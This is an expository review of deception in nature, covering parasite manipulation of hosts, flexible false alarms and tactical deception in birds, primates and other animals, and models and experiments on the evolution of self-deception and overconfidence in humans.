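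The secretion evidently does more than feed the ants. But calling this manipulation in the narrow sense would require evidence that the colony does worse because its workers stay. The workers still receive food, and guarding the plant while drugged might leave them no worse off than guarding it undrugged.

Chemical mimicry helps some beetles in ant nests to pass as ants, and some secrete substances that seem to calm their hosts. *A Mesozoic clown beetle myrmecophile* (Zhou, Ślipiński and colleagues, 2019) describes a 99-million-year-old relative of these beetles in amber. The fossil has gland openings in the right place to release such substances, and what may be hardened secretion beside one of them. If this interpretation is correct, insects were influencing ants chemically not long after ants first formed colonies.

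### Whether the host is manipulated, sick or defending itself

Infected animals are ill, and illness changes behaviour. A mouse weakened by infection may be slow to run from a cat even if the parasite hasn't evolved to make it slow. *Behavior out of control* therefore counts a change in behaviour as manipulation only if it benefits the parasite more than ordinary exploitation of the host would.

The host may also be acting in its own interest. Masoudi and colleagues point out that a dying insect might be trying to reproduce, fight the infection or avoid passing it to its relatives. An ant that leaves its nest to die could protect its sisters, and since they share its genes, selection could favour this. Such a defence would explain why an infected ant leaves, but not why it then clamps its jaws to a plant in a good position for the fungus to drop spores on other ants.

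Comparing equally deadly infections helps to rule out sickness alone as the cause of climbing. *Beauveria* and *Metarhizium* are fungi that kill many kinds of insect, typically without making them climb. One species, *Metarhizium rileyi*, inactivates the same moulting hormone as *egt*, yet its victims do not seem to die high on plants. So neither dying nor losing that hormone is enough to make an insect climb.

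A parasite's effect on behaviour is hard to separate from the severity of the infection. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Baculoviruses manipulate host lipid metabolism via adipokinetic hormone signaling*, suppressed hormones that infected cotton bollworms use to release energy from fat. The caterpillars died lower down, but they also had less virus and crawled less. When the team added coconut oil to their diet, the caterpillars had more virus and died sooner and higher up. These results show that climbing depends on energy from fat. They don't show whether the virus directs the climbing, because it changed together with the severity of the infection.

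Masoudi and colleagues describe another experiment on the same species, in which a drug that blocks the breakdown of sugar made the virus multiply more but the caterpillars climb less. If climbing were just a symptom that got worse as the virus multiplied, the caterpillars should have climbed more. But the drug may have reduced climbing by depriving them of energy, so the result is only moderate evidence against the sickness explanation.

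Timing offers another test, because a worm that must be eaten to reach its next host gains nothing if a predator eats the first host too early. Hafer‐Hahmann (2026), in *The Evolution and Ecology of Host Manipulation in Helminth Parasites*, combined 207 studies of such worms, covering 82 kinds of parasite and 80 kinds of host. She measured each effect as the difference between infected and uninfected hosts, divided by the typical variation among individuals. Positive numbers mean infection probably made hosts easier to catch.

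| Stage of the parasite | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Too immature to infect the next host | 0.08 | −0.32 to 0.44 |
| Becoming ready | 0.32 | −0.07 to 0.70 |
| Ready to infect the next host | 0.72 | 0.35 to 1.09 |

This pattern fits manipulation, but it could also arise because older worms are larger and do more damage. Stronger evidence comes from parasites that change their host's behaviour in opposite directions at different ages. The tapeworm *Schistocephalus solidus* and the roundworm *Camallanus lacustris* both do this to copepods, which are tiny crustaceans. The copepod becomes less active while the worm is immature, which should help it avoid predators, and more active once the worm can infect a fish that eats the copepod. Sickness that steadily worsened would not produce this reversal.

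*Inter- and intraspecific conflicts between parasites over host manipulation* studied copepods infected with both a roundworm and a tapeworm, only one of which was ready to infect a fish. A mature roundworm completely overrode the immature tapeworm's effect on the copepod, while a mature tapeworm only partly overrode the immature roundworm's. The proposed explanation is that both species may reduce the copepod's activity in a similar way, so a worm that ends its own effect also disrupts the other's. If so, neither species would need a special adaptation for competing with the other.

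The most direct test is to see whether predators eat infected hosts more often than uninfected ones, but researchers have seldom done this. Hafer-Hahmann found such measurements for mature parasites in only 32 papers. The average effect size was 1.04, with a wide interval of 0.31 to 1.82. She also found strong signs that researchers published large effects more readily than small ones. Effects seemed weaker in hosts that researchers had infected than in hosts that had caught the parasite naturally, perhaps because some wild animals already behave oddly and catch parasites as a result. Because biologists disagree about how to identify side effects of infection, she included any change likely to help the parasite reach its next host. Her averages therefore show that infection makes hosts easier prey, but not how much of this is adaptation.

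### Toxoplasma and the fear of cats

*Toxoplasma gondii* is a single-celled parasite that can infect most warm-blooded animals but reproduces sexually only in cats. Masoudi and colleagues and Hafer‐Hahmann both cite it as an example of a manipulator. In 2000, Manuel Berdoy and colleagues reported that healthy rats avoided places that smelled of cat urine, while infected rats did not, and some seemed to prefer them. This looked like an adaptation for getting rats eaten by cats.

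More recent evidence has weakened that interpretation. In 2020, Madlaina Boillat and colleagues gave infected mice a wider range of tests. The mice were generally less anxious, explored more and were less wary of the scents of predators, including those other than cats. The changes were greatest in mice with the most parasite cysts, which the team took as a sign of more inflammation during the brain infection. These results suggest that the loss of fear of cats is part of a broad change in behaviour, which inflammation could cause even if the parasite has no adaptation for reaching cats.

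General fearlessness could still help the parasite, depending on what else kills mice. Suppose cats kill mice at rate *c*, other predators at rate *o*, and disease, cold and everything else at rate *m*. The chance that a mouse eventually dies in a cat's mouth is

*c* / (*c* + *o* + *m*)

With invented rates of 1, 4 and 5, this is 10 per cent. If infection doubles the danger from all predators, the chance rises to 2/(2 + 8 + 5), or 13 per cent. If it doubles the danger from cats alone, the chance is 2/(2 + 4 + 5), or 18 per cent. If predators killed every mouse, *m* would be zero and the chance would be 20 per cent with or without general fearlessness. Theoretical models similarly predict that being eaten by unsuitable predators selects against manipulation, unless the manipulation targets the right predator.

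The mouse experiments therefore count against a parasite adaptation that specifically removes the fear of cats, but they do not rule out a less specific one. To decide between adaptation and side effect, researchers would need to know whether cats in the wild catch infected rodents more often than uninfected ones, and whether parasites that reduce fear more also reach more cats.

### How often host manipulation evolved

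No one has counted the origins of host manipulation as thoroughly as those of brood parasitism, and any count would depend on which doubtful cases it included. *Effect of Different Light Spectrum in Helicoverpa armigera Larvae* claims that manipulation evolved in all the major lineages of parasites, but gives no number. Hafer‐Hahmann found that the parasites' family tree accounted for only 0.3 per cent of the variation in how strongly they changed their hosts, so closely related worms were hardly more alike in this respect than distantly related ones. She interprets this as consistent with repeated independent origins, but the same result could occur if manipulation arose only a few times and its strength then changed quickly. Large measurement errors could also hide a resemblance between relatives, and her main model left 84 per cent of the variation unexplained.

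Better evidence of separate origins comes from unrelated parasites that cause the same unusual behaviour. Baculoviruses, *Ophiocordyceps* and *Entomophthora* all make insects climb before they die, and the two fungi belong to different phyla, the broadest divisions of fungi. The flatworm *Dicrocoelium dendriticum* makes infected ants climb at night and bite onto vegetation, where grazing mammals swallow them. These ants stay alive for several days, unlike those infected by *Ophiocordyceps*. The last common ancestor of flatworms and fungi was not a parasite of insects, and viruses share no common ancestor with either in the ordinary sense. The ability to make insects climb therefore probably has at least four origins.

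These parasites share a precondition, which is that healthy insects already climb and respond to light and hormones, so a parasite only has to change when they do. Even so, most fungi that infect a wide range of insects have not evolved this kind of control. The fungi that have evolved it typically infect only a few host species.

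## Deception that animals learn or adjust to the situation

An animal that learns can change its behaviour within minutes, whereas an orchid cannot change its scent when bees stop coming. The capacity to learn from results evolved by selection, but each animal finds out for itself when deception benefits it.

Gulls stamp on the ground to bring up earthworms, which flee to the surface when they feel similar vibrations from a digging mole. A gull need only have learned that food appears when it stamps, as d'Isa and colleagues explain. Herons attract fish by putting bread, feathers or insects on the water. However, biologists have consistently documented aggressive mimicry by behaviour alone in only a few species, according to *Aggressive Mimicry and the Evolution of the Human Cognitive Niche*.

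A single capacity to learn can produce many deceptive acts, including some that no ancestor performed, so a new deceptive act does not count as a separate evolutionary origin of deception. It is also hard to tell what causes such an act. A false alarm, for example, could come from an inborn rule (level two on Mitchell's scale), trial and error (level three), or a plan to make another animal believe something false (level four).

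### Drongos that change their false alarms

The fork-tailed drongo, a black bird of southern Africa, spends over a quarter of its time following other animals, such as meerkats and birds called pied babblers. When it sees a predator, it gives an alarm call and the other animals run for cover. Because the drongo keeps watch, they can spend less time looking for danger and more time feeding. But when one of them finds a large piece of food, the drongo may give the alarm with no predator in sight and take the food the fleeing animal leaves behind. Theft provides 23 per cent of the drongo's food by weight.

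Flower, Gribble and Ridley (2014), in *Deception by Flexible Alarm Mimicry in an African Bird*, studied 64 wild drongos in the Kalahari Desert. These birds made 51 kinds of false alarm call, 45 of which imitated the alarms of other species. Each bird knew between 9 and 32 kinds.

To find out what the imitations add, the team gave food to 20 babblers and played drongo calls to each. The babblers took longer to resume feeding after an imitated alarm than after the drongo's own alarm. It made no difference whether the drongo was imitating a babbler or a starling.

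A second experiment tested whether varying the alarm matters. Each of 22 babblers heard three alarms played 20 minutes apart. Their response weakened when all three were the same, but when the third was different they responded as strongly as they had at first.

Wild drongos seem to exploit this. In 151 repeat attempts to rob the same victim, drongos changed their call about three quarters of the time. They were more likely to change it after a failure, and doing so made the next theft more likely to succeed. Both differences were only just statistically significant, so the playbacks are stronger evidence than the observed thefts that variety works.

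The drongo's true alarms help keep the share of false ones below the level at which victims should stop responding. Changing calls also helps, because a babbler that has grown used to one false alarm still responds to another. Changing calls would fail if victims distrusted the individual drongo instead of the call, or eventually grew used to its whole repertoire.

Drongos may not need theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others, to use alarms this flexibly. The psychologist Nathan Emery, quoted in Yong's *The Bird That Cries Wolf Changes Its Lies* (2014), thinks a "win-stay, lose-shift" rule would be enough, in which a bird repeats a call that brought food and tries another if it did not. Flower also doubts that drongos intend to manipulate minds.

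One could test this by looking at thefts that fail for different reasons. A babbler might flee but take the food with it, in which case the alarm has worked but the theft has failed. A drongo following the simple rule should still change its call, while one that understood why the babbler fled would have no reason to.

### How capuchins and jays respond to false alarms

Brandon Wheeler (2009) studied false alarms in wild tufted capuchin monkeys in Argentina by putting pieces of banana on small platforms hung from trees. Dominant monkeys could easily keep the others away from these platforms. Low-ranking monkeys gave nearly all the false alarms, mostly on or near a platform. They used a "hiccup" call that capuchins also give when they see wild cats or snakes. Listeners often fled, and the caller got to the food.

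However, listeners ignored about 70 per cent of the hiccups they heard while competing for food. Wheeler and Hammerschmidt (2012), in *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls*, tested whether false alarms sound different from true ones. After they allowed for differences between individual callers, a statistical method matched calls to their causes no better than chance. When they played recordings to monkeys that were not competing for food, the monkeys became watchful or fled in 11 of 12 trials with false alarms and 10 of 12 with true ones.

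The listeners therefore seem to judge by the situation instead of the sound. This may be a defence against deception, or monkeys busy competing for food might ignore calls of every kind. The experiments also do not show that callers intend to deceive, because a monkey that once called near a platform and then found it empty of other monkeys could learn to call there again.

Siberian jays pay attention to who is calling. Neighbours that intrude on a territory sometimes give false warnings to get at food. In playback experiments reported in *Who do you trust?* (Cunha and Griesser, 2021), breeding jays fled sooner and stayed away longer after warnings from former members of their group than from neighbours or strangers. A deceiver would not overcome this kind of defence by changing its calls.

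### Bluffs and disguises that depend on the situation

Some animals adjust a deception to the situation, though there is no evidence that they learned to do so. In the 1980s, for example, Roy Caldwell and his colleagues found that newly moulted mantis shrimps (stomatopods), which are weak, often bluffed intruders with threats instead of abandoning their burrows. An inborn rule to threaten anything that enters the burrow would produce this behaviour, so the mantis shrimp need not know that it is weak or that its opponent might think it strong.

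Male mourning cuttlefish use deception more selectively. Culum Brown and colleagues (2012) found that a courting male can display male colours to a female on one side of his body and female colours to a rival on the other. The rival apparently sees two females and does not interrupt. Males did this in 39 per cent of the cases in which they were between one female and one rival, and never in other groupings. If two rivals were present, one of them might see the male colours.

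That selectivity may not require planning, because the cuttlefish could be following a rule such as "show female colours towards a lone male while courting". Raising males without rivals and watching how they behave when they first meet one would help to show whether such a rule is inborn or learned.

### Mice that hide beside the exit

d'Isa and colleagues make a stronger claim about black-striped mice. Near a forest outside Warsaw, they set up wooden chambers baited with chocolate cream. Mice could enter or leave each chamber only through a single tube. Sometimes a mouse inside heard another coming, moved to one side of the tube's opening and kept still. When the newcomer had passed and was facing away, the first mouse escaped through the tube.

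The team recorded 143 encounters involving black-striped mice and counted 21 of these dodges. Black-striped mice dodged in 11 per cent of encounters with each other but in 36 per cent of those with another species, mostly the larger and dominant yellow-necked mouse. Yellow-necked mice dodged in only one of their 64 encounters.

d'Isa and colleagues argue that the dodge is neither instinctive nor simply learned. Evolution could not have prepared mice for a plastic tube, and an instinct to flee should have sent them to the far wall. The mice also varied how long they waited before escaping. They first dodged on day 7 in one study period and day 10 in the other, before any fights in the chambers could have taught them to. They might have practised in burrows, but the burrows of these mice usually have several exits. The team concludes that the mice were probably working out a new solution and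 intended to deceive, though it presents this as a hypothesis and not a fact.

The evidence for intention is weaker than this suggests. In 12 of the 21 cases, the mouse just moved to one side, which the team counted as a dodge. Only eight cases included an escape while the other mouse was distracted. Ruling out a few specific instincts and learned responses also does not rule out combinations of more general ones. A mouse that avoids the path of an approaching animal, keeps still when one is near and runs when the way is clear could dodge without considering what the other mouse believes. It could even plan its escape route without planning to create a false belief.

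According to d'Isa and colleagues, nobody can prove intention in another animal or, strictly speaking, in another person. Absolute proof is impossible, but experiments can still make one explanation more likely than another.

### Experiments that test what a deceiver understands

Some experiments keep a rival nearby and vary what it can see. Legg and Clayton (2014) found that Eurasian jays tended to hide food behind an opaque barrier instead of a transparent one when another bird was watching. Macaques seem less sensitive to what others can see when they hide their matings. *Tactical deception to hide sexual behaviour* (Overduin-de Vries, Spruijt and colleagues, 2015) found that macaques relied on distance from others rather than on being out of sight. An animal can stay far from a rival without understanding what the rival can see.

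Even the jays' choice has a simpler explanation. *Spontaneous Innovation for Future Deception in a Male Chimpanzee* notes that an animal can learn what tends to happen when another has a direct line of gaze, without any concept of seeing. For example, a jay might have learned that it lost more food when it could see another bird's eyes.

Thomas Bugnyar, Stephan Reber and Cameron Buckner (2016) tried to rule out this explanation with ravens. The ravens first learned to look through a peephole into the next room. Later, the researchers played raven sounds from that room. The ravens guarded their hidden food against discovery when the peephole was open but not when it was closed. They had no gaze to follow, so they probably drew on their own experience of the peephole. This is good evidence that ravens can take account of what others might see, but it does not show that they try to give others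 false beliefs.

Chimpanzees can also adjust to one another's tricks. In one experiment, only a female called Belle knew where food was hidden. When a male called Rock kept taking it from her, she began waiting until he was far away or looking elsewhere before going to it. He then started to walk off as if uninterested and turn round suddenly once she moved. Each might have been anticipating what the other believed, but both could also have learned what worked over repeated trials.

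### Brain size and reported deception

If deception depends on learning about companions, animals that are better at such learning should deceive more. A stronger claim, the Machiavellian Intelligence hypothesis, is that the demands of social life, including deception, drove the growth of primate brains.

Byrne and Corp (2004), in *Neocortex size predicts deception rate in primates*, compared 18 primate species, including lemurs, monkeys and apes. The neocortex, the outer part of the brain, is especially large in monkeys and apes. After Byrne and Corp adjusted for how much each species had been studied, species with a larger neocortex had higher rates of reported tactical deception. Neither group size nor the size of the rest of the brain had a significant effect.

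In the University of St Andrews' *Monkeying around* (2004), Richard Byrne attributes this result to rapid social learning, which lets a primate keep track of many individuals and their past dealings. He does not take it as evidence that apes understand false beliefs.

The rates come from a catalogue that Byrne and Andrew Whiten compiled by asking primatologists for cases they had seen. In a well-known example, a young baboon near an adult with food screamed as if attacked. Its mother chased the adult away, and the youngster ate the food. The baboon may have planned this, or it may have learned to scream because an earlier, genuine scream was rewarded. The catalogue includes the case because it counts as tactical deception either way.

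Byrne and Whiten (1992), in *Cognitive Evolution in Primates*, found especially high rates of deception in baboons and chimpanzees, and no records in lemurs and their relatives. But people who study chimpanzees may also be more likely to interpret an ambiguous act as deception. Suppose chimpanzees and lemurs each perform ten ambiguous acts in 1,000 hours of observation. If observers of chimpanzees report five as deception and observers of lemurs report one, the recorded rates differ fivefold although the animals behave alike. Adjusting for hours of study does not remove this bias.

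The comparison shows that experts report more deception in primates with a larger neocortex. This is some evidence that these primates deceive more, but it cannot show whether they intend to deceive or whether deception caused the neocortex to grow. Flexible deception also doesn't require a primate's brain, since drongos do it too.

### Cooperation as a cause of deception

Byrne expected that a measure of cooperative skill would have produced a similar correlation. *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception* (McNally and Jackson, 2013) proposes that cooperation directly favors deception. When animals help only those that help them, one that cheats openly soon gets little help, so one that can hide its cheating has an advantage.

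Their model has three strategies. Cooperators try to help only other cooperators, open cheats never help, and deceivers also never help but conceal it. Cooperators mistakenly help a cheat they have recognised in a fraction *s* of rounds. If they fail to recognise a deceiver with probability *q*, they help it in a fraction

*q* + *s* − *q* × *s*

of rounds. Suppose that help is worth 1.5 to the receiver and costs the helper 0.5, that *s* is 0.2, and that concealment costs a deceiver 0.2. In a population of cooperators, each gains 1 per round, while a rare open cheat gains 0.3. A rare deceiver that escapes recognition 80 per cent of the time gets help in 84 per cent of rounds and gains 1.06, so deceivers spread. If it escapes only half the time, it gains 0.7 and deceivers cannot spread.

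Deceivers that spread in this way destroy the cooperation they exploit. Open cheats then do better, because concealment lowers a deceiver's payoff. McNally and Jackson find that deceivers can last if they become easier to recognise as they become more common. If *q* equals the fraction of the population that is not deceiving, the example settles at 68 per cent cooperators and 32 per cent deceivers. Both gain about 0.56 per round, while an open cheat would gain only 0.2.

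A study of 24 primate species tested the prediction that species that cooperate in more ways also deceive more. Each species got one point for each of three kinds of cooperation: forming coalitions, sharing food and helping to care for others' young. Species with higher scores had more reported deception, whether or not the data included captive animals. Neocortex size had no significant effect once the analysis included cooperation and how much each species had been studied.

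This does not refute Byrne and Corp, because with only 24 species, the estimate for wild animals was too imprecise to rule out a substantial effect of neocortex size. Both studies rely heavily on the same catalogue, so a bias in its records could affect both. McNally and Jackson call their comparison only initial support for their hypothesis, because the records are almost all anecdotes and the cooperation score ignores how often a species cooperates.

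Marc Hauser's 1992 study of rhesus monkeys provides better evidence that animals respond to concealment. Monkeys that found food called to the others 45 per cent of the time. Those that kept quiet and were caught with food received more aggression than those that had called, and silent females ate less. Such punishment gives monkeys a reason to announce food, but it also gives those that keep quiet a reason to avoid being caught.

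## Whether self-deception evolved: theory and experiments

A monkey that hides food from its group risks attack only if the others notice. In his 1976 foreword to Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, the biologist Robert Trivers suggested that deceivers could escape notice by believing their own falsehoods. A man who sincerely thinks he is a brilliant driver can say so without showing any signs of lying. If Trivers is right, natural selection has favoured false beliefs in the deceiver as well as in the victim.

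### Trivers's hypothesis

von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, set out the hypothesis in full. They argue that people who believe their own falsehoods have three advantages over people who knowingly lie:

- They give fewer signs of lying, such as nervousness or a changed tone of voice.
- They avoid the mental work of keeping the truth in mind while saying something else.
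- They are likely to face less retaliation if others discover the falsehood, since an honest mistake provokes less anger than a lie.

They add that people who overrate themselves appear more confident than is warranted, which brings social benefits even when they aren't trying to deceive anyone about anything specific.

Von Hippel and Trivers argue that one person can be both the deceiver and the deceived because the mind is divided in several ways. People have unconscious memories and attitudes that can differ from their conscious ones, and some mental processes run automatically while others are under deliberate control. Accurate information could therefore remain in one part of the mind while a false belief guides what the person says.

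The hypothesis has to overcome an obvious objection, which is that people who believe falsehoods make bad decisions. Suppose a falsehood brings *G* if others believe it and loses *L* if they see through it. They see through a knowing lie with probability *d*₁ and a sincere falsehood with probability *d*₂. If the lower mental effort saves *M* and the bad decisions lose *E*, believing the falsehood is better than knowingly lying when

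(*d*₁ − *d*₂) × (*G* + *L*) + *M* > *E*

If *G* is 10 and *L* is 20 (invented values), reducing the chance of detection from 30 to 20 per cent is worth 3, but reducing it to 28 per cent is worth only 0.6, which even small errors of judgement could outweigh.

The size of this reduction is therefore crucial. In laboratories, people detect lies only slightly more often than they would by guessing. Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019) point out in *Deception and Self-Deception* that these tests may underestimate how well people detect lies told by a spouse or a job applicant. But if people are also bad at detecting lies in everyday life, a liar gains little by believing the lie.

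Dawson and de Meza, in *Talking the talk, not walking the walk*, raise the problem of why listeners believe sincere people if self-deception is widespread. A listener who can tell that a speaker is sincere learns what the speaker believes, but not whether it is true. Selection should maintain listeners' trust in confident people only while enough of those people are as good as they think, just as it should maintain predators' avoidance of a harmless butterfly's warning colours only while enough animals with those colours are harmful.

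### Other explanations for false beliefs

Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017), in *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*, say the dominant explanation of self-deception in psychology and economics is that it protects people from threatening information. On this view, people believe flattering things because it is comforting, whether or not anyone else is listening. Comfort alone cannot explain why selection would favour the habit, because feeling safe near a lion would not help an animal leave more offspring. The explanation is more plausible if thinking well of oneself also makes people persist at difficult tasks, or if false comfort is a side effect of something useful.

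Some apparent self-deception may be simple error. People usually know more about their own performance than about anyone else's, which could lead them to overrate themselves at easy tasks and underrate themselves at hard ones. A student who answers most of the questions on an easy test may forget that everyone else probably did too, and after a hard test she may assume that the others struggled less. *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance* (Protte, 2025) revisits a 2005 experiment in which people voted on whether a bonus should depend on performance or on a lottery. When the task was hard and money was at stake, most voted as if they expected to do worse than others. A general tendency to inflate one's abilities would not produce this result.

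People can also reason in a biased way without any part of the mind intending to deceive. A man who wants to believe he is healthy may doubt a bad test result but readily accept a good one. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, whom Scientific American interviewed for *Living a Lie*, calls the concept of self-deception misleading because no part of the mind deliberately fools another part that is the "self". His objection works against the idea that one part of the mind literally lies to another, but it has less force against von Hippel and Trivers, whose theory requires only that some information not reach the beliefs that guide speech.

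Biased judgements can also be useful when one kind of mistake is much worse than another. Haselton and Nettle (2006) call this error management in *The Paranoid Optimist*. Suppose a hiker sees something that could be a snake or a stick. Stepping back from a stick does 1 unit of harm in wasted effort, and treading on a snake does 99. She should step back whenever the chance of a snake is above 1 per cent, so she will often step back from sticks.

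But she doesn't have to believe that each stick is a snake, only that the risk isn't worth taking. In *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases* (2013), Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues similarly distinguish biased beliefs from biased outcomes. An inaccurate belief can lead to the best available action, and an action that looks biased can come from an accurate belief. They argue that evolutionary explanations of overconfidence and self-deception had not properly addressed this distinction. Anneli Jefferson examines error management as an explanation of unrealistic optimism and finds both conceptual problems and evidence against it.

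### Overconfidence that wins contests

Overconfidence might also be useful in a contest where nobody deceives anyone else. *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2011) models two individuals that want the same resource, worth *r*. If only one claims the resource, it gets it without a fight. If both claim it, they fight, each loses *c*, and the stronger one takes the resource. Each claims the resource if it thinks it is stronger than its opponent. It misjudges its opponent's strength by a random amount, and it adds a fixed bias to its estimate of its own strength. This bias is positive for overconfident individuals and negative for underconfident ones.

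To see how overconfidence can help, take an individual that would win only one fight in five against an opponent that claims the resource half the time. Its average gain from claiming is

0.5 × *r* + 0.5 × (0.2 × *r* − *c*) = 0.6 × *r* − 0.5 × *c*

If the resource adds 2 to an individual's payoff and a fight subtracts 1, the expected payoff from claiming the resource is 0.7, while holding back gains nothing. An individual that judged its strength accurately would hold back because it would expect to lose a fight. An overconfident one would claim the resource and do better on average, because its opponent often doesn't fight for it.

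In the simplest version of the model, each individual overestimates or underestimates its opponent by the same amount. When the resource is worth more than one and a half times the cost of a fight, the whole population becomes overconfident. When it is worth less than a third of that cost, underconfidence does best. In between, overconfident and underconfident individuals can coexist, and accurate ones can last only if errors about opponents are small.

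Johnson and Fowler also simulated a more realistic version in which errors vary in size. Overconfidence evolved when *r* was more than about 0.7 times *c*, and underconfidence evolved when *r* was less than that. Accurate self-assessment was stable only exactly at the threshold. If winning a fight costs a fifth as much as losing one, the threshold falls to 0.45 times *c*. In both versions, greater uncertainty about opponents favoured a larger bias.

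These results depend on a crude decision rule. The individual in the example could estimate its strength correctly and still claim the resource because it was worth the risk. It needs a false belief only because the model does not let it take *r* and *c* into account. Johnson and Fowler reply that simple rules can be quicker and easier to evolve than careful calculation. That may be true, but it would mean that overconfidence helps by correcting for a limited mind, not that it is an advantage in contests generally.

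Ramírez and Marshall (2015), in *Self-deception can evolve under appropriate costs*, changed the model to answer this criticism. In their version, one individual owns the resource, another challenges the owner for it, and each considers what it could gain or lose. In a simplified version where challengers always fight, owners who misjudge their opponents still do best with some bias, unless the resource is worth exactly twice the cost of a fight.

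They then added Trivers's idea. Each simulated individual has one bias in how strong it thinks it is and another in how strong it appears to others. Exaggerating its strength to others carries a penalty, and there is a further penalty if the two biases differ, which represents the effort of lying knowingly. After 5,000 generations in a population of 500, individuals that believed their own exaggerations did best if the resource was valuable enough and opponents were hard enough to judge.

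Ramírez and Marshall's model counters the objection that self-deception could not survive in fights, where a weak animal that believes itself strong may be badly hurt. The model assumes that knowing deception takes more effort, so it isn't evidence that this is true of real animals. *The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game* (Li, Szolnoki and colleagues, 2016) also lets the two traits, overconfidence and bluffing, evolve separately. It describes bluffing as a clear but risky advantage, and overconfidence as potentially harmful to the individual that has it.

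Johnson and Fowler call the overconfidence in their model "purely" self-deception because no one in it bluffs. However, the individuals in the model have only an inflated estimate of their own strength and no better information, so their mistake is useful but does not amount to self-deception.

### Whether an audience changes what people believe

Trivers's hypothesis predicts that people will become more overconfident when they expect to have to persuade someone. The explanations that treat self-deception as a source of comfort or as plain error do not predict this.

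Schwardmann and van der Weele tested this with 288 people in Munich. The researchers gave participants a ten-minute intelligence test and put them into anonymous groups of four. They then told half the participants that they could earn €15 by convincing other people, face to face, that they had done well. The other half did not know this yet. Everyone then estimated their chance of being in the top two of their group. The researchers paid them in a way that made an honest estimate the best choice, and promised not to show the estimates to other participants.

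Two of every four people are in the top two, so accurate estimates should average about 50 per cent. The people who expected to persuade others averaged 62.0 per cent and the rest averaged 57.8. The difference was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out one unusually pessimistic person. They therefore repeated the experiment with 400 people. This time the averages were 60.8 and 54.4 per cent, which is much stronger evidence.

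People who did not know they would have to persuade anyone also overrated themselves, by 7.8 points in the original experiment and 4.4 in the repeat. Expecting to persuade someone added 4.2 points in the original, about a third of the total overconfidence, and 6.4 in the repeat, a little over half. The rest could come from comfort, error, or a habit of overconfidence that people carry into situations where it has no use.

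The researchers also tested whether confidence makes people more persuasive. Before meeting anyone, each of the 144 people in the persuading group saw a coloured ball drawn by computer. The ball had a 75 per cent chance of being black if the person was in the top two, and a 75 per cent chance of being red if not. Someone who had put their chance of being in the top two at 60 per cent should raise it to 82 per cent after a black ball and lower it to 33 per cent after a red one. Because the colour was sometimes wrong, people who had performed equally well ended up with different levels of confidence by luck.

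Each person then sat opposite an evaluator and said a single sentence giving their chance of being in the top two, which could be any number they liked. For each extra point of private confidence, evaluators rated a person's chance 0.32 points higher (95 per cent interval 0.07 to 0.57). Only about half of this effect came through the stated number. The rest presumably came through voice, face or posture, as Trivers's hypothesis requires.

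Together, the two results imply that self-deception raises the evaluation by only one or two points out of 100, if expecting to persuade someone adds 4 to 6 points of confidence and each of those points adds 0.32 to the evaluation. Natural selection can still favor such a small advantage if it recurs often enough and the harm from overconfidence is even smaller.

In a third of the sessions, evaluators had a three-minute lesson in detecting lies. These evaluators seemed to judge people by their real performance and ignore their confidence, which would count against the hypothesis. But the random feedback in those sessions happened to match most people's real performance, so the researchers could not separate the effects of ability and confidence.

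### How people come to believe what they argue for

Smith and colleagues studied how people who have to persuade others come to hold biased beliefs. In their experiment, described in Scientific American's *Living a Lie*, they paid people to write persuasively that a man called Mark was either likeable or unlikeable. Before writing, participants watched short videos of him and could stop when they wanted. Those who had to praise Mark stopped sooner if the early videos showed him behaving well. They came to like him more, and other participants found their writing more convincing. The same thing happened in reverse for those who had to criticise him.

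Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Strategically delusional*, combined both approaches. Their participants were more likely to overestimate their own test performance if they expected to have to persuade others. When they could look for information about how they had done, they searched in ways that tended to bring good news, and the extra confidence made them more persuasive. These results agree with the Munich experiments, which is encouraging. But von Hippel took part in both this study and the one about Mark, so Schwardmann and van der Weele's work is the more independent test.

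A biased search leads to a biased belief, but Zhang and Rand (2024), in *Self-Persuasion When Incentivized to Persuade Other People*, ask whether persuading oneself in this way counts as self-deception. Someone who stops watching after three flattering videos of Mark has never seen the unflattering ones, so she has no accurate picture of him to hide from herself. She may have avoided the later videos because she suspected what they would show, or she may have stopped because she had enough to write about.

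The Munich experiment is better evidence on this point. Both groups had just taken the same test and had the same kind of memories of it, and neither could look for more information before giving an estimate. The less confident group had no one to persuade, so its estimates show roughly what people conclude from those memories without that motive. The other group probably had equally good information and used it less well. It would help to know whether that group's estimates came back down after the chance to persuade had passed, because a drop would suggest that its members had kept the better information.

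### Students who overrate themselves

In *Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others*, Lamba and Nityananda (2014) looked for the same effect outside the laboratory. They asked 73 first-year students at two London universities to predict the grade and rank that each member of their tutorial group, including themselves, would get on the next assignment. The students had started university about three weeks earlier, and almost none had known each other before. They earned £1 for each correct prediction.

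The researchers measured self-deception as a student's prediction for herself minus her actual grade, and deception as her classmates' typical prediction for her minus the same grade. They then used a partial correlation to estimate how closely the two measures were related after allowing for the actual grade or rank. A value of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Prediction | After the first tutorial | About six weeks later |
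|---|---|---|
| Grades | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Ranks | 0.42 | 0.47 |

Classmates tended to overrate students who overrated themselves, and the relationship was no weaker after six weeks. They also tended to underrate students who underrated themselves. This second finding is difficult to explain by evolution, because it is hard to see what the underconfident students gained. Lamba and Nityananda suggest that underconfidence might sometimes help people avoid conflict or extra work.

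A more serious problem is that one assignment is a poor measure of ability. Suppose a student who normally gets Bs has a bad week and gets a D. If she and her classmates all predicted a B, she counts as self-deceived and as having deceived them, although everyone judged her ability correctly. Controlling for her grade does not solve this, because the grade is the faulty measure. Schwardmann and van der Weele also point out that a trait such as extraversion could affect both confidence and other people's opinions in such data.

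Chance can make overconfidence look useful. Earlier research found that very overconfident children's performance held up better than other children's over the course of a memory task. *Does Overconfidence Really Confer Adaptive Benefits to Children's Learning?* (2026) reports the same pattern in 30 children aged six to eight, but attributes it to how researchers chose the groups. A child who scores below her prediction looks overconfident, but if the low score was partly bad luck, her next score will probably be closer to her usual level, whatever she believes about herself.

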